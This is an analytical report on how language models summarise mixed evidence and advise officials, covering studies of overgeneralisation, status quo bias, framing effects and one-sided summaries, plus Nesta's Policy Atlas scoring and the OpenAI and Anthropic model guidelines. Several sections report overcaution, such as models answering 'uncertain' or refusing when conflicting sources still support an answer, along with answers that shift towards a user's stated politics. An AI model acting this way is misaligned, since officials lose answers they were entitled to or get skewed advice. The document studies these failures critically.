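Some answers report a finding without its limits. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet is a powerful way to prevent heart disease. The reviewers had rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low and called the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original scientific texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it dropped a limit on who the finding applied to, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into advice. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly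 five times as high in LLM summaries as in human-written ones.

One objection is that this comparison penalises ordinary changes of wording. "The drug reduced pain in the trial" and "the drug reduces pain" differ in tense, but many readers would take them to mean the same thing, and scientists switch between the two. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often a summary would mislead a reader. The comparison with human summaries is harder to dismiss because the same rules applied to both, though part of the gap could arise because medical writers conventionally report trials in the past tense.

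Changing a description into advice is more serious for an AI advisor. A summary that turns "evening opening cut the average wait by six days" into "clinics should open in the evening" doesn't account for the extra £3 a visit, and the official may not notice.

### When conflicting sources justify abstaining

Excessive caution can also produce wrong answers. Another MedEvidence question is about whether a surgical drain affects the formation of lymphocysts, which are pockets of fluid. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" on the grounds that the two studies were inconsistent. The reviewers had pooled the same studies and found no significant difference.

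Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, argue that a system that refuses whenever its sources disagree is "no better" than one that gives a confident wrong answer. Conflicting sources can often still support a useful answer with appropriate limits. They say a model should abstain only when the documents together do not contain enough information to answer the question.

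Mishra and colleagues trained models to first mark each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one, or irrelevant. The model then decides which of five patterns the documents form, and either answers with citations or refuses. The patterns come from *DRAGged into Conflicts*, a 2025 paper by Cattan and colleagues. The examples and suggested answers in this table are invented.

| Pattern | Example from the evening clinics | A suitable answer |
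|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Two reports both give a six-day fall in waits | Report the six days |
| Complementary information | One report covers waits and another covers costs | Report both |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | One study finds shorter waits and another finds longer ones | Report both and explain how the studies differ |
| Outdated information | An old report puts the extra cost at £2 and a new one at £3 | Give the new figure and its date |
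| Misinformation | A leaflet claims there was no extra cost, but the accounts show £3 | Correct the claim |

None of these patterns is by itself a reason to refuse. An advisor would be right to refuse if, for instance, the official asked about patients' health and every document was about waiting times or costs.

Mishra and colleagues tested four open models on 736 examples, 128 of which called for a refusal. They measured refusals with an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's refusals that were correct with the share of necessary refusals it made. Before training, no model scored above 0.429, which is not far above the score of about 0.30 that a system would get by refusing every question. After training, every model scored at least 0.826, even with a prompt of only 40 words.

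The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models may already be better at deciding when to abstain without this training. A panel of LLMs wrote most of the labels in the training data, though people reviewed the examples. The experiment still shows that developers can train and measure a model's decision to abstain separately from the quality of its answers.

The mixed result for the evening clinics fits the second pattern, because the reports on waits and costs don't contradict each other. A model that followed the rule would report the six days and the £3, even if it declined to give an overall verdict. A model that treated declining a verdict as refusing to answer could withhold figures that nobody disputes.

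### A benefit and a harm in the same summary

Most of these tests score how models handle conflicting or uncertain evidence, usually for one outcome at a time. One MedEvidence question is whether adding surgery to chemotherapy and radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus increases deaths from treatment. Surgery increased them from 0.8% to 9.3% in one trial and from 3.5% to 12.8% in another, and 21 of the 24 models answered correctly. The question leaves out what the surgery achieves, which a patient would also need to know. The school trial measured both absences and infections, and a minister choosing between the two rules would want to know both results.

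SciConBench covers whole conclusions, so it can detect a missing harm, but it gives harms no more weight than other facts. Suppose a review's conclusion has eight facts about benefits and two about harms. A summary with all eight benefits and no harms has a recall of 0.8, while one with four benefits and both harms has a recall of 0.6. If their precision is the same, the first summary scores higher, although its readers would think the treatment dominated the alternative.

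Jung and colleagues found similar omissions when they read 30 answers by hand. Models often reported a few prominent outcomes, such as deaths or pain, and left out others that matter to patients, such as quality of life. The researchers warn that this is a particular problem for people weighing trade-offs, but they did not count how often a model reported a benefit without the matching harm.

Research on health screening may be more relevant to reporting mixed outcomes. *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study* checks the answers that laypeople get from chatbots against guidelines for communicating medical evidence. Such guidelines generally call for presenting benefits and harms together, because screening can save some people's lives and lead others to unnecessary treatment.

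SciConBench could be adapted to measure directly whether an answer reports both the main benefit and the main harm, each with the right direction and certainty. It already splits each conclusion into facts and checks whether an answer covers them. Someone would still need to label each fact as a benefit, a harm or neither, and then count the answers that meet this standard.

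## The 2026 status quo study: the same trade-off, different advice

For *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in Environmental Research Communications in 2026, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada gave chatbots the same policy trade-offs twice, once as a new plan and once as a policy already in force, and the advice often changed. They put the facts in the question to avoid the factual errors a language model can make when it summarises Cochrane reviews.

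In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks a chatbot whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it, even though the trade-off between birds and emissions is the same.

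### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 24 scenarios by crossing four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. In each scenario they raised the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, with a "new" and an "existing" version of every step. This gave 24 × 100 × 2 = 4,800 prompts for each chatbot and 28,800 answers from six chatbots. A separate AI model sorted the answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

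Chatbots advised adopting a plan about 34% of the time when it was labeled new, and keeping it about 70% of the time when it was labeled existing. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

The effect was much less clear outside policy. The researchers also asked for recipes and home heating advice, and found no strong sign of a preference for the status quo in either. They call their result on electric cars tentative.

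### Where the figure of 7.5 comes from

Wynes and colleagues report that the odds of advice to proceed were 7.5 times higher for existing plans than for new ones. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, restated this as "7.5 times more likely". That is impossible, because the rate for new plans was 34%, and 7.5 times 34% is 255%. Advice to proceed was about twice as common for existing plans as for new ones.

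Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For existing plans they are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, and for new plans 0.34/0.66, or about 0.52. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 4.5, still well below 7.5.

The likely reason for the gap is that the 7.5 compares prompts that are alike in other ways, such as the size of the trade-off, while the 70% and 34% are averages over all of them. Odds ratios shrink when rates are averaged first. These invented figures reproduce the published ones:

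| | New plan | Existing plan | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sacrifice | 56.5% | 90.7% | 7.5 |
| Large sacrifice | 11.5% | 49.4% | 7.5 |
| Average of the two | 34% | 70% | 4.5 |

The label multiplies the odds by 7.5 in each of the first two rows, but by only 4.5 when the odds are calculated from the averages. Both numbers are correct, though different handling of the "unclear" answers could explain part of the gap. Most readers will find the two percentages more useful than either ratio.

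### The weights behind the answers

Because the trade-offs run from 1% to 100%, we can use the answers to roughly estimate the chatbots' weights. Suppose a larger percentage always means a greater sacrifice, and a chatbot backs the plan up to some percentage, its switching point, and rejects it beyond that. The share of answers in favour then equals the switching point. For example, a chatbot with a switching point of 34% would back the plan in 34 of the 100 prompts.

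On that reading, the average switching point was about 34% for new plans and 70% for existing ones. The chatbots in effect gave a plan's benefits twice as much weight once the plan existed, even though its consequences were the same. Real answers are probably less orderly. The turbine scenario is also far from the average, because the chatbot rejected a new pause that would have meant a loss of only 1%.

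A similar shift would matter for the evening clinics, which cost 50p a visit for each day they take off the wait. An advisor that valued each day at 35p when the clinics were only proposed, and at 70p once they were running, would oppose introducing them and later oppose ending them. Each recommendation would sound sensible, and the official would not see that the advisor had doubled the weight it gave to waiting time.

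### Does changing a policy cost enough to justify this?

When a policy changes, officials have to write new rules, firms have to adjust, and people may have made plans around the old arrangement. An advisor could therefore favour whatever is already in place without being inconsistent. The researchers kept the main trade-off constant, but the turbine scenario, as reported, does not remove these burdens of changing the rule, so this defence remains possible.

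The averages allow a check on how large the cost would have to be. Let *b* be the value of a plan's benefits and *s* the cost of changing policy, both measured on the same percentage scale as the sacrifice. The advisor should adopt a new plan if the sacrifice is below *b* − *s*, and keep an existing one if it is below *b* + *s*. Setting these to 34 and 70 gives

*b* = 52 and *s* = 18

so changing the policy would have to be as bad as giving up 18% of the emissions savings. That is plausible for a plan that requires new equipment. It is hard to believe for a rule that stops turbines during migration, especially since the lost savings recur every year and most of the cost of changing a rule comes once.

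The turbine pair alone is much weaker evidence than the averages, because someone who values the birds at almost exactly 1% of the savings could give both answers if changing the rule itself had any downside.

An existing policy may also be evidence about priorities. If a government already pauses its turbines, it has presumably decided that the birds are worth more than 1% of the savings, and an advisor could reasonably adopt that weight. But the advisor should tell the staffer that it has done so, because a staffer considering repeal may be questioning that judgement.

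In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes accepts that a preference for the status quo can be useful, as with proven medical advice, but objects to it on climate because present arrangements cause high emissions. He suggests that users ask a chatbot to make the case for something new. That would bring out neglected arguments, but the answer would be one-sided and wouldn't show how much weight the chatbot gives each outcome. A conditional verdict would be the same in both versions: "The pause is worthwhile if protecting the birds matters more to you than 1% of the emissions savings." The advisor could list any cost of changing the rule separately.

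### Other explanations for the turbine answers

Advising against a new pause and advising against repeal both mean answering "no" and recommending inaction. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which language models endorsed inaction more often than people did. The models also leaned towards "no" when a question was reworded so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant before.

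*CogBias* (2026) separates status quo bias, a preference for the current state, from omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than an equally harmful action. The turbine example can't distinguish between them. An example in which a pause expires unless the government renews it would distinguish them, because keeping the status quo would then require action and a "yes" answer.

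People show a status quo bias too. In an experiment reported in *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large, nationally representative sample rated a town layout that put cycling and walking ahead of driving. People rated the layout lower when it was planned than when it was already in place, and this affected their ratings more than whether they cycled or regularly drove. An official with the same bias would have little reason to question a chatbot's advice to leave things alone.

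### A status quo chosen at random

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) excluded both defences in one experiment, which used 32 everyday decisions with two options each. The prompt labelled one option as the status quo, but stated that the label had been assigned at random and that switching cost nothing. The models gave the probability that a particular option was better for the person in the story. The label's effect is the difference between their answers when that option had the label and when the other option had it.

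None of the planned tests confirmed a status quo effect, and several of the average differences were small. When the label was instead a recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances, the models' estimates changed a lot. That is reasonable, because such advice contains information that a random label lacks. The study included recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

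Jhang adds that failing to confirm an effect does not prove there is none. The tasks also differ from the policy scenarios in that they concern personal decisions and ask for a probability, so a model that favours "no" cannot give that answer. The two results are compatible if chatbots treat an existing policy as informative or expensive to change, but other differences between the experiments could explain them equally well. Adding Jhang's two statements to the turbine prompts would directly test the first explanation.

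Earlier results also conflict. Jhang cites one set of experiments in which models preferred change on average and another in which they preferred the status quo.

### Gains, losses and "uncertain"

Framing means describing a choice differently without changing its consequences, and the status quo label is one way to do it. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested another, in which a "60% chance of a favourable outcome" becomes a "40% chance" of not getting it. Its test, FrameBench-HPS, has 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, each at four probabilities of success. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to every version.

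The answer differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases. It reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases, and the other 98.1% of changes involved "uncertain".

| Answer with gain wording | Answer with loss wording | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 |
| All other changes | | 171 |

In about 92% of the changes, the loss wording moved the advice one step towards "no". Someone who checked only for reversals would conclude the models were almost perfectly stable.

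In many of these cases, a model that abstained by answering "uncertain" would have given a definite answer if the same probability had been worded differently. An official who reads "uncertain" will probably assume instead that the evidence is weak or the values are in dispute. Some of the changes in answer are random. In a follow-up with three models, answers differed in 7.1% of comparisons between identical wordings and 34.3% of comparisons between opposite wordings.

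The best remedy was to state both probabilities, for instance "a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure". In the follow-up, this cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves and ignore the wording cut the rate only to 22.8%. A system that rewrites the user's question into a standard form before answering may therefore do better than one told to be unbiased.

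Zhang and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was right, and consistent advice can still be bad. A model that answered "uncertain" to everything would show no framing effect. They also tested the remedy only on probabilities. For a policy, the equivalent might be to describe the outcomes with and without it in the same terms, then state whether it is in force and what changing that would cost.

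### The weights in a social budget

Asking a model to divide money reveals its weights more directly. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reports an experiment from April 2026 in which four models split the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. Each model did this six times for each country, giving 48 budgets.

Under one simple assumption, the share an area receives is its weight. Suppose that doubling the spending on an area always does the same amount of good there, however much it already receives. The best budget then maximises

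w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + … + w₁₂ ln x₁₂

where each *x* is the spending on an area and the weights add up to 1. The solution is to give each area a share of the budget equal to its weight.

| Share of Spain's social budget | Pensions and older people | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate real share in Europe | 40–45% | 1–3% |
| Average of the four models | 15.3% | 8.7% |

Allocations also differed between models. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9% of the Spanish budget and Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 25.6%, a difference of about $69 billion in a budget of $390 billion. Claude's six answers all fell between about 24% and 26%, so a user who asked it again to check the figure would have been reassured by a similar answer.

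The comparison with real budgets exaggerates the gap on pensions. The European reference shares for pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing add up to about 94%, which leaves only about 6% for education, justice and the environment, which the models also had to fund. Comparing the ratio of housing to pension spending avoids this problem. Real budgets allocate about 5 cents to housing for every dollar on pensions, while the models allocated about 57 cents.

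A real budget isn't the right answer either, because governments owe much of their pension spending under promises made decades ago, and a model might reasonably allocate more to housing. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect what people talk about, since housing gets more public attention than pensions. The study's prompts may have contributed, because they mentioned a housing crisis in Spain and housing shortages in German cities. But both prompts also mentioned ageing, and the models still gave pensions a low share. All four models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the particular shares may be out of date.

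The weights can also depend on who is asking. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that models' answers on environmental questions shifted towards a political position the user had stated. An advisor is often right to follow a user's priorities, but a stated ideology is a poor substitute for asking the user how much weight to give housing relative to pensions. Two ministers from different parties could each receive a budget that matched their politics and mistake it for independent advice.

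### Summaries that mention only one side

An AI system can influence a reader without recommending anything. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 experiment in which 2,004 American adults saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, drawn entirely from those results, that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

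This table shows changes in points on a six-point scale, compared with people who saw no summary. A positive number means a more favourable view.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Views on policy | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

The summaries shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, which is small for one person but could matter across millions of searches. Only the summaries of harms had significant effects on intentions and policy views. However, the difference in strength between the two kinds of summary was not significant, so these results don't establish that harms persuade people more. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic.

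The summary still had an effect even though the evidence on the other side was on the same page. An AI advisor that tells an official only about the shorter waits at the evening clinics can't rely on a link to the accounts to correct that impression. Participants' trust in the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly, although they found the summaries of harms more useful.

The experiment measured opinions immediately after people saw a single page of results they could not click, so it doesn't show how long the effects last or whether reading the sources would weaken them. The researchers also deliberately asked for one-sided summaries. Ordinary summaries can leave out outcomes, as the comparisons with Cochrane reviews found, and they can change the tone of a text. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues,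 2025), four older models summarised news interviews and product reviews, and changed the tone in 21.86% of cases. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and the summaries rarely turned praise into criticism or the reverse.

Xu and colleagues did not test a summary that gave both benefits and harms. Their results show that leaving out one side sways readers, but not what readers would conclude from a summary that included both.

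## Policy Atlas: an AI evidence tool for government officials

British officials already use Policy Atlas, an AI tool that summarises research on policies. It searches academic and government documents, groups the policies it finds, and rates the strength of the evidence on each. Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, built it and made it open source. According to Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*, about 100 people across government had tried it by September 2026, including staff in the energy, health and culture departments, and it had handled more than 1,000 searches.

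Policy Atlas is modelled on Nesta's comparison of more than 30 policies for reducing obesity, which set out the likely impact, quality of evidence and cost of each. That comparison took a team of specialists two years, and Nesta wants any policy team to be able to produce something similar in a fraction of the time. The scoring method Nesta has published so far covers only the quality of the evidence, so a policy can get the top score whether it helps, harms or does both.

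### From a search to a summary

An official describes a policy problem. The tool searches OpenAlex, an index of more than 400 million academic works, and Overton, which holds more than 20 million policy documents. One OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, screens each document for relevance using its title and abstract, and another, GPT-5.2, classifies the kind of evidence it contains. The tool then extracts the interventions, outcomes, effect sizes and main conclusions, groups documents about similar interventions into themes, scores each theme, and writes a summary with citations.

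The theme scores matter because many users won't read much further. When Nesta interviewed people with experience of government, a former adviser to the prime minister imagined needing the key evidence for a meeting in two hours. Another interviewee wanted "three top lines". Analysts with a couple of weeks wanted to study the sources, but both groups wanted a list of interventions ranked by strength of evidence and by impact.

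### Why Nesta dropped its star rating

At first, an LLM used written criteria to score each document out of five stars. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that the ratings were inconsistent and that the model struggled to compare documents as different as a clinical trial and a think-tank report. Users often couldn't tell how the tool had arrived at a rating, so they had no way to challenge it.

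An early version of the tool also rated each intervention's predicted impact from one to five. Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* defines one on that scale as "speculative claims" and five as strong causal evidence, so this rating, like the tool's other one, measured the evidence. If the scale were applied literally, a policy that excellent trials had shown to be harmful would have scored five for impact.

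### Categories, scores and explanations

In the new method, the LLM chooses a category of evidence for each document, and fixed rules turn it into a score. Systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, get five stars. Expert opinion gets one, and other kinds of evidence fall in between. The tool lowers the scores of causal studies with small samples. Weaker documents stay on the list, and users see each document's category and the LLM's reason for choosing it.

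This is an improvement because an official can check a label like "systematic review" more easily than a rating of "three stars". The official can open the document and might find that it is only an informal summary of other people's work.

Nesta tested the classification on 90 documents that people had already labelled. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right category for 69 of them (76.7%). Because the sample was small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 84%. The figure may also be slightly too high, because Nesta picked the winning combination on the same 90 documents. It doesn't show how serious the errors were. Mistaking a systematic review for expert opinion would take four stars off a document's rating, while confusing two neighbouring categories might take off one or none.

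Even a correct category is only a rough guide to quality. A careless review of poor studies still counts as a systematic review, and the tool classifies it from the title and abstract alone. Cochrane reviewers would lower their certainty grade for such evidence, and they grade each outcome separately.

Nesta admits that its hierarchy reflects one view of what counts as good evidence. Someone planning adult social care may learn more from interviews with 15 people who use a service than from a large trial. In that case, it would make little sense to penalize the interviews for their small sample.

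### One score for a group of studies

To score a theme, the tool takes the highest score among its documents, ignoring any whose category the LLM was not confident about. It then applies caps, for example if the theme rests on a single study or on small samples. As a formula, the theme's score is

T = min(max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), c)

where each *s* is the score of one document and *c* is the lowest cap that applies. What the documents found doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

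Suppose the official with the evening clinics asks what happened when other regions tried evening opening, and the tool finds these six invented documents. (Nesta's scale supplies the scores of 5 and 1. The 3 is an assumption.)

| Document | Score | Effect on the average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic review of 20 studies | 5 | Three days longer, because clinics moved daytime staff to the evening |
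| Observational study, first region | 3 | Four days shorter |
| Observational study, second region | 3 | Five days shorter |
| Observational study, third region | 3 | Two days shorter |
| Commentary by a clinic manager | 1 | Shorter |
| Commentary by a health economist | 1 | Shorter |

If no cap applies, the theme scores 5. Five of the six documents report a benefit, but the score comes entirely from the one that reports harm. A hurried official who sees five stars above a list of mostly favorable findings could easily conclude that excellent evidence supports evening opening, when the best evidence is against it. The score would still be 5 if the review had found that waits got three days shorter.

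Averaging the six scores would give about 2.7, which is worse than taking the highest. Two commentaries don't make a good review weaker, and with an average anybody could lower a theme's score by publishing more of them. The highest score is a sensible measure of how good the best evidence is, but the official is more likely to be asking whether that evidence favours the policy.

The highest score is also sensitive to a single mistake. If a theme contains 20 weak documents and the LLM has a 2% chance of mistaking any one of them for a systematic review, the chance of at least one such mistake is

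1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

and one is enough to raise the whole theme to five stars. The real error rate is unknown. The confidence filter and the caps should catch some of these mistakes, but a model can also be confidently wrong.

### A high score on a mixed result

The six documents are an example of evidence conflict, since they disagree about one indicator. The score has the same gap when the documents agree. If every document, including the review, found shorter waits and a higher cost per visit, the theme would still score 5, and it should, because the evidence on both effects would be strong. But the five stars would only mean that researchers know what evening opening does. An official who concludes from them that evening opening works is adding a judgment that the score doesn't include.

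A single score can also cover outcomes with very different evidence behind them. If 18 of the review's 20 studies measured waiting times and two measured costs, the finding on costs would get the same five stars as the finding on waiting times.

Nesta's public descriptions of Policy Atlas don't mention a label for the direction of an effect or a warning when documents disagree. Nesta's technical guide, *Backend overview*, lists parts of the program for screening, analysis, synthesis and summaries, but gives no scoring rules. The written summaries may well report harms and disagreements, but the reader then depends on an LLM to mention them, and Google's AI summaries left out about two thirds of what Cochrane reviewers had concluded.

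The tool already extracts outcomes and effect sizes, so it has most of what it needs for a better display. For the six documents in the table, and supposing that the review also found a higher cost per visit, the display might look like this:

| Outcome | Strongest evidence of improvement | Strongest evidence of worsening |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 3 (three observational studies) | 5 (review of 20 studies) |
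| Cost of a visit | None found | 5 (the same review) |

If a row has scores in both columns, the evidence for that row conflicts. An official can find a mixed result by comparing the rows. The table would also need to show the size of each effect, since a 3p rise would not justify closing a clinic, however strong the evidence for it. Policy Atlas has an open-source licence, so a department could add such a table itself.

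Other organisations already rate the strength of evidence separately from the direction of an effect. The Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity that works to prevent youth violence, gives each approach one rating for its evidence and another for its impact, on a scale from harmful to high. An impact rating like this would have shown the harm in the invented review. But a single impact rating for a whole policy would still hide a mixed result, because it combines the outcomes.

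The gap will matter more as Nesta adds its planned comparisons of policy options against doing nothing and, later, an analysis of value for money. If such a comparison ranked options by strength of evidence alone, a policy that 30 good trials had shown to fail would rank above a promising one with only three trials. Nesta says the tool is not meant to replace human judgement, but officials would struggle to judge harms that a ranking doesn't show.

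### Small trials by other policy bodies

Other organisations have tried AI on policy documents. Swetha Ramachandran and Thomas Griffin of CGIAR, an international agricultural research network, had three chatbots summarise evaluations and reports for its donors. *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation* (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026) describes a system at the Stockholm Environment Institute that scores policies from audits and evaluations. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot that the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office commissioned with its research service. At Cambridge, Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle compared four ways of finding themes in United Nations documents (*AI archetypes for policy analysis*, 2026).

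| Trial | Size | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| CGIAR | Three chatbots, six documents and four donors, so 72 summaries, with one person scoring them | Accuracy, specificity, clarity and fit to the donor |
| Stockholm Environment Institute | 81,758 extracts from 2,164 documents, but only 67 to 102 test extracts for each of nine variables | Whether software put extracts in the right category |
| UK development office | 19 research products, ten researchers and three tools | Researchers' opinions of the tools |
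| Cambridge | 63 documents and five experts | Which themes each method found |

None of these trials measured whether a summary kept both the gain and the loss from a mixed result. The CGIAR trial came closest. All three chatbots did worse on detailed country studies than on other evaluations and strategic reviews, and Ramachandran and Griffin suspect that the complex methods and findings were hard to summarise "without flattening". This is plausible, but only two of the six documents were country studies. ChatGPT's summaries were the clearest to read but scored lowest overall, and a third of them needed substantial revision, so readability was a poor guide to quality in this trial.

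Unlike Policy Atlas, the Stockholm system includes the direction of outcomes in its score. An LLM extracts passages from each document, and smaller models classify them. A good outcome scores 95 points, no outcome 20 and a negative outcome 5. In a simple average, a benefit and a harm together would get 50, while a benefit and no effect would get 57.5, so a harm would lower the score only slightly more than no effect would. Dzebo and Kappe use a more elaborate formula, with bonus points for documents that contain several top-rated findings, but they describe no matching deduction for several harms. They say that they designed the score to find well-evidenced success and that a low score may reflect a failed policy, incomplete reporting or both. An official who saw only the final score, from 0 to 100, could not tell which of these explained a low one.

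They also found that general-purpose language software treats "achieved 40% of the target" and "achieved 90% of the target" as nearly the same phrase, so they trained theirs to distinguish them. Its accuracy is unclear because their text gives an average of 90% across the nine variables, but the figures in their table average about 85%. For one variable, the text gives 100% and the table gives 79.7%.

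In the UK development office's pilot, researchers rated the tools "ideal" for four of the 19 products, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for three. The researchers found the tools most useful for getting to know a subject. Avis and colleagues had told them not to let AI write any of the text, so the pilot provides no evidence about AI-written summaries. The pilot ended in April 2025, and such results go out of date quickly. For example, Avis and colleagues cite two researchers who found in 2023 that two thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed did not exist, but who recommended its Deep Research tool for the same task two years later.

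Ramachandran and Griffin also did not measure whether checking a chatbot's summary takes less time than writing one. An official with a meeting in two hours may not check the summary at all.

The Cambridge comparison is most relevant to how Policy Atlas groups documents. A script sent each text separately to a 2024 OpenAI model, which returned 57 overlapping themes. Turobov and Coyle set the rules for merging them, which left nine. They point out that whoever writes those rules decides which themes exist. In Policy Atlas, the grouping can also change the scores. If the tool merged evening opening with weekend opening, a strong review of weekend clinics could give the combined theme five stars even if every study of evening clinics was weak.

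## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Policy Atlas runs on OpenAI models, so its summaries depend partly on how OpenAI trains them to handle questions with two sides. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue.

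Suppose somebody gives a model the figures for the evening clinics and asks, "Did this policy work? Answer yes or no." Under either document, the right reply depends on who is asking and on the instructions from the business running the product. Readers mostly have to infer how the general rules apply to this request.

### OpenAI: balance unless somebody asks for a side

In the Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. The root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by those of developers (businesses that build products on the models) and then those of users. Only an explicit request can override a user-level default, but context alone can override a guideline, the weakest kind of rule.

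In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) made objectivity a user-level default. It told the model to answer factual questions from the best-supported evidence, and to answer most moral questions by giving the relevant context without taking a stance. The exceptions were fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, which the model should call wrong. The question about the clinics is partly factual and partly moral, so a model that followed both rules would probably present the outcomes separately.

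OpenAI has revised the Spec at least twice since then but has kept the default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. The model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

The 2025 edition includes sample answers to two questions of this sort. One user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved answer lists the advantages of each, then gives a conditional verdict, suggesting adoption for someone who wants to give a home to a dog in need and a breeder for someone with specific needs, such as a hypoallergenic breed. Another user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The approved answer gives arguments on both sides and concludes that the decision means balancing revenue, economic impact and values. It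 doesn't estimate the revenue or the lost investment, or show which priorities would favour which choice. A conditional verdict, like the one in the dog answer, would be more helpful to a legislator.

OpenAI also told the model to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it, but these can conflict. If nine in ten patients care only about waiting times, but the accounts establish the extra £3 beyond doubt, a model that went by acceptance would write much more about waits than cost, even though the evidence would justify treating them equally. For a mixed result, evidence seems the better guide because readers are most likely to miss a cost that few people think about.

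Refusing to answer at all would break another of the 2025 rules. OpenAI says that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is a form of agenda, because it "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". An official who gets no answer about the evening clinics may well leave them as they are. A model that reports both figures and withholds only the verdict does not break this rule, because it has still discussed the subject.

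The question also contains the assumption that a policy either worked or didn't. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. If that guidance covers this kind of premise, a model could reasonably point out that the clinics did better on one measure and worse on another before trying to answer yes or no.

### Anthropic: what the user is trying to do

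Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that to be helpful, Claude should interpret what a person wants from the exchange "neither too literally nor too liberally", and consider the deeper goal behind the request and any unstated standards the answer should meet. In its example, a user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal.

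The same reasoning probably applies to "answer yes or no". Someone who writes this usually wants a short reply that commits to something, but may not want a single word that leaves out half the result. A two-sentence reply is still short and can mention the £3. If a program will read the reply and accepts only one word, however, the model should take the instruction literally and weigh the results before it answers.

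Anthropic also warns Claude against the opposite mistake of assuming too much about what people "really" want, and says it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life and purview. An official can set the clinics' opening hours, within any limits the region sets, while a voter can decide only how to vote.

Anthropic also tells Claude that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe and that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is justified. Simply declining to answer about the clinics would therefore be hard to defend, because the model could at least have worked out the 50p.

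### A voter, an official and a business

The voter asked for a yes or no answer but didn't state any priorities. OpenAI's rule lets a user explicitly ask for a perspective, but "answer yes or no" doesn't identify one. A model that replies "yes" therefore has to assume how much a day's wait matters.

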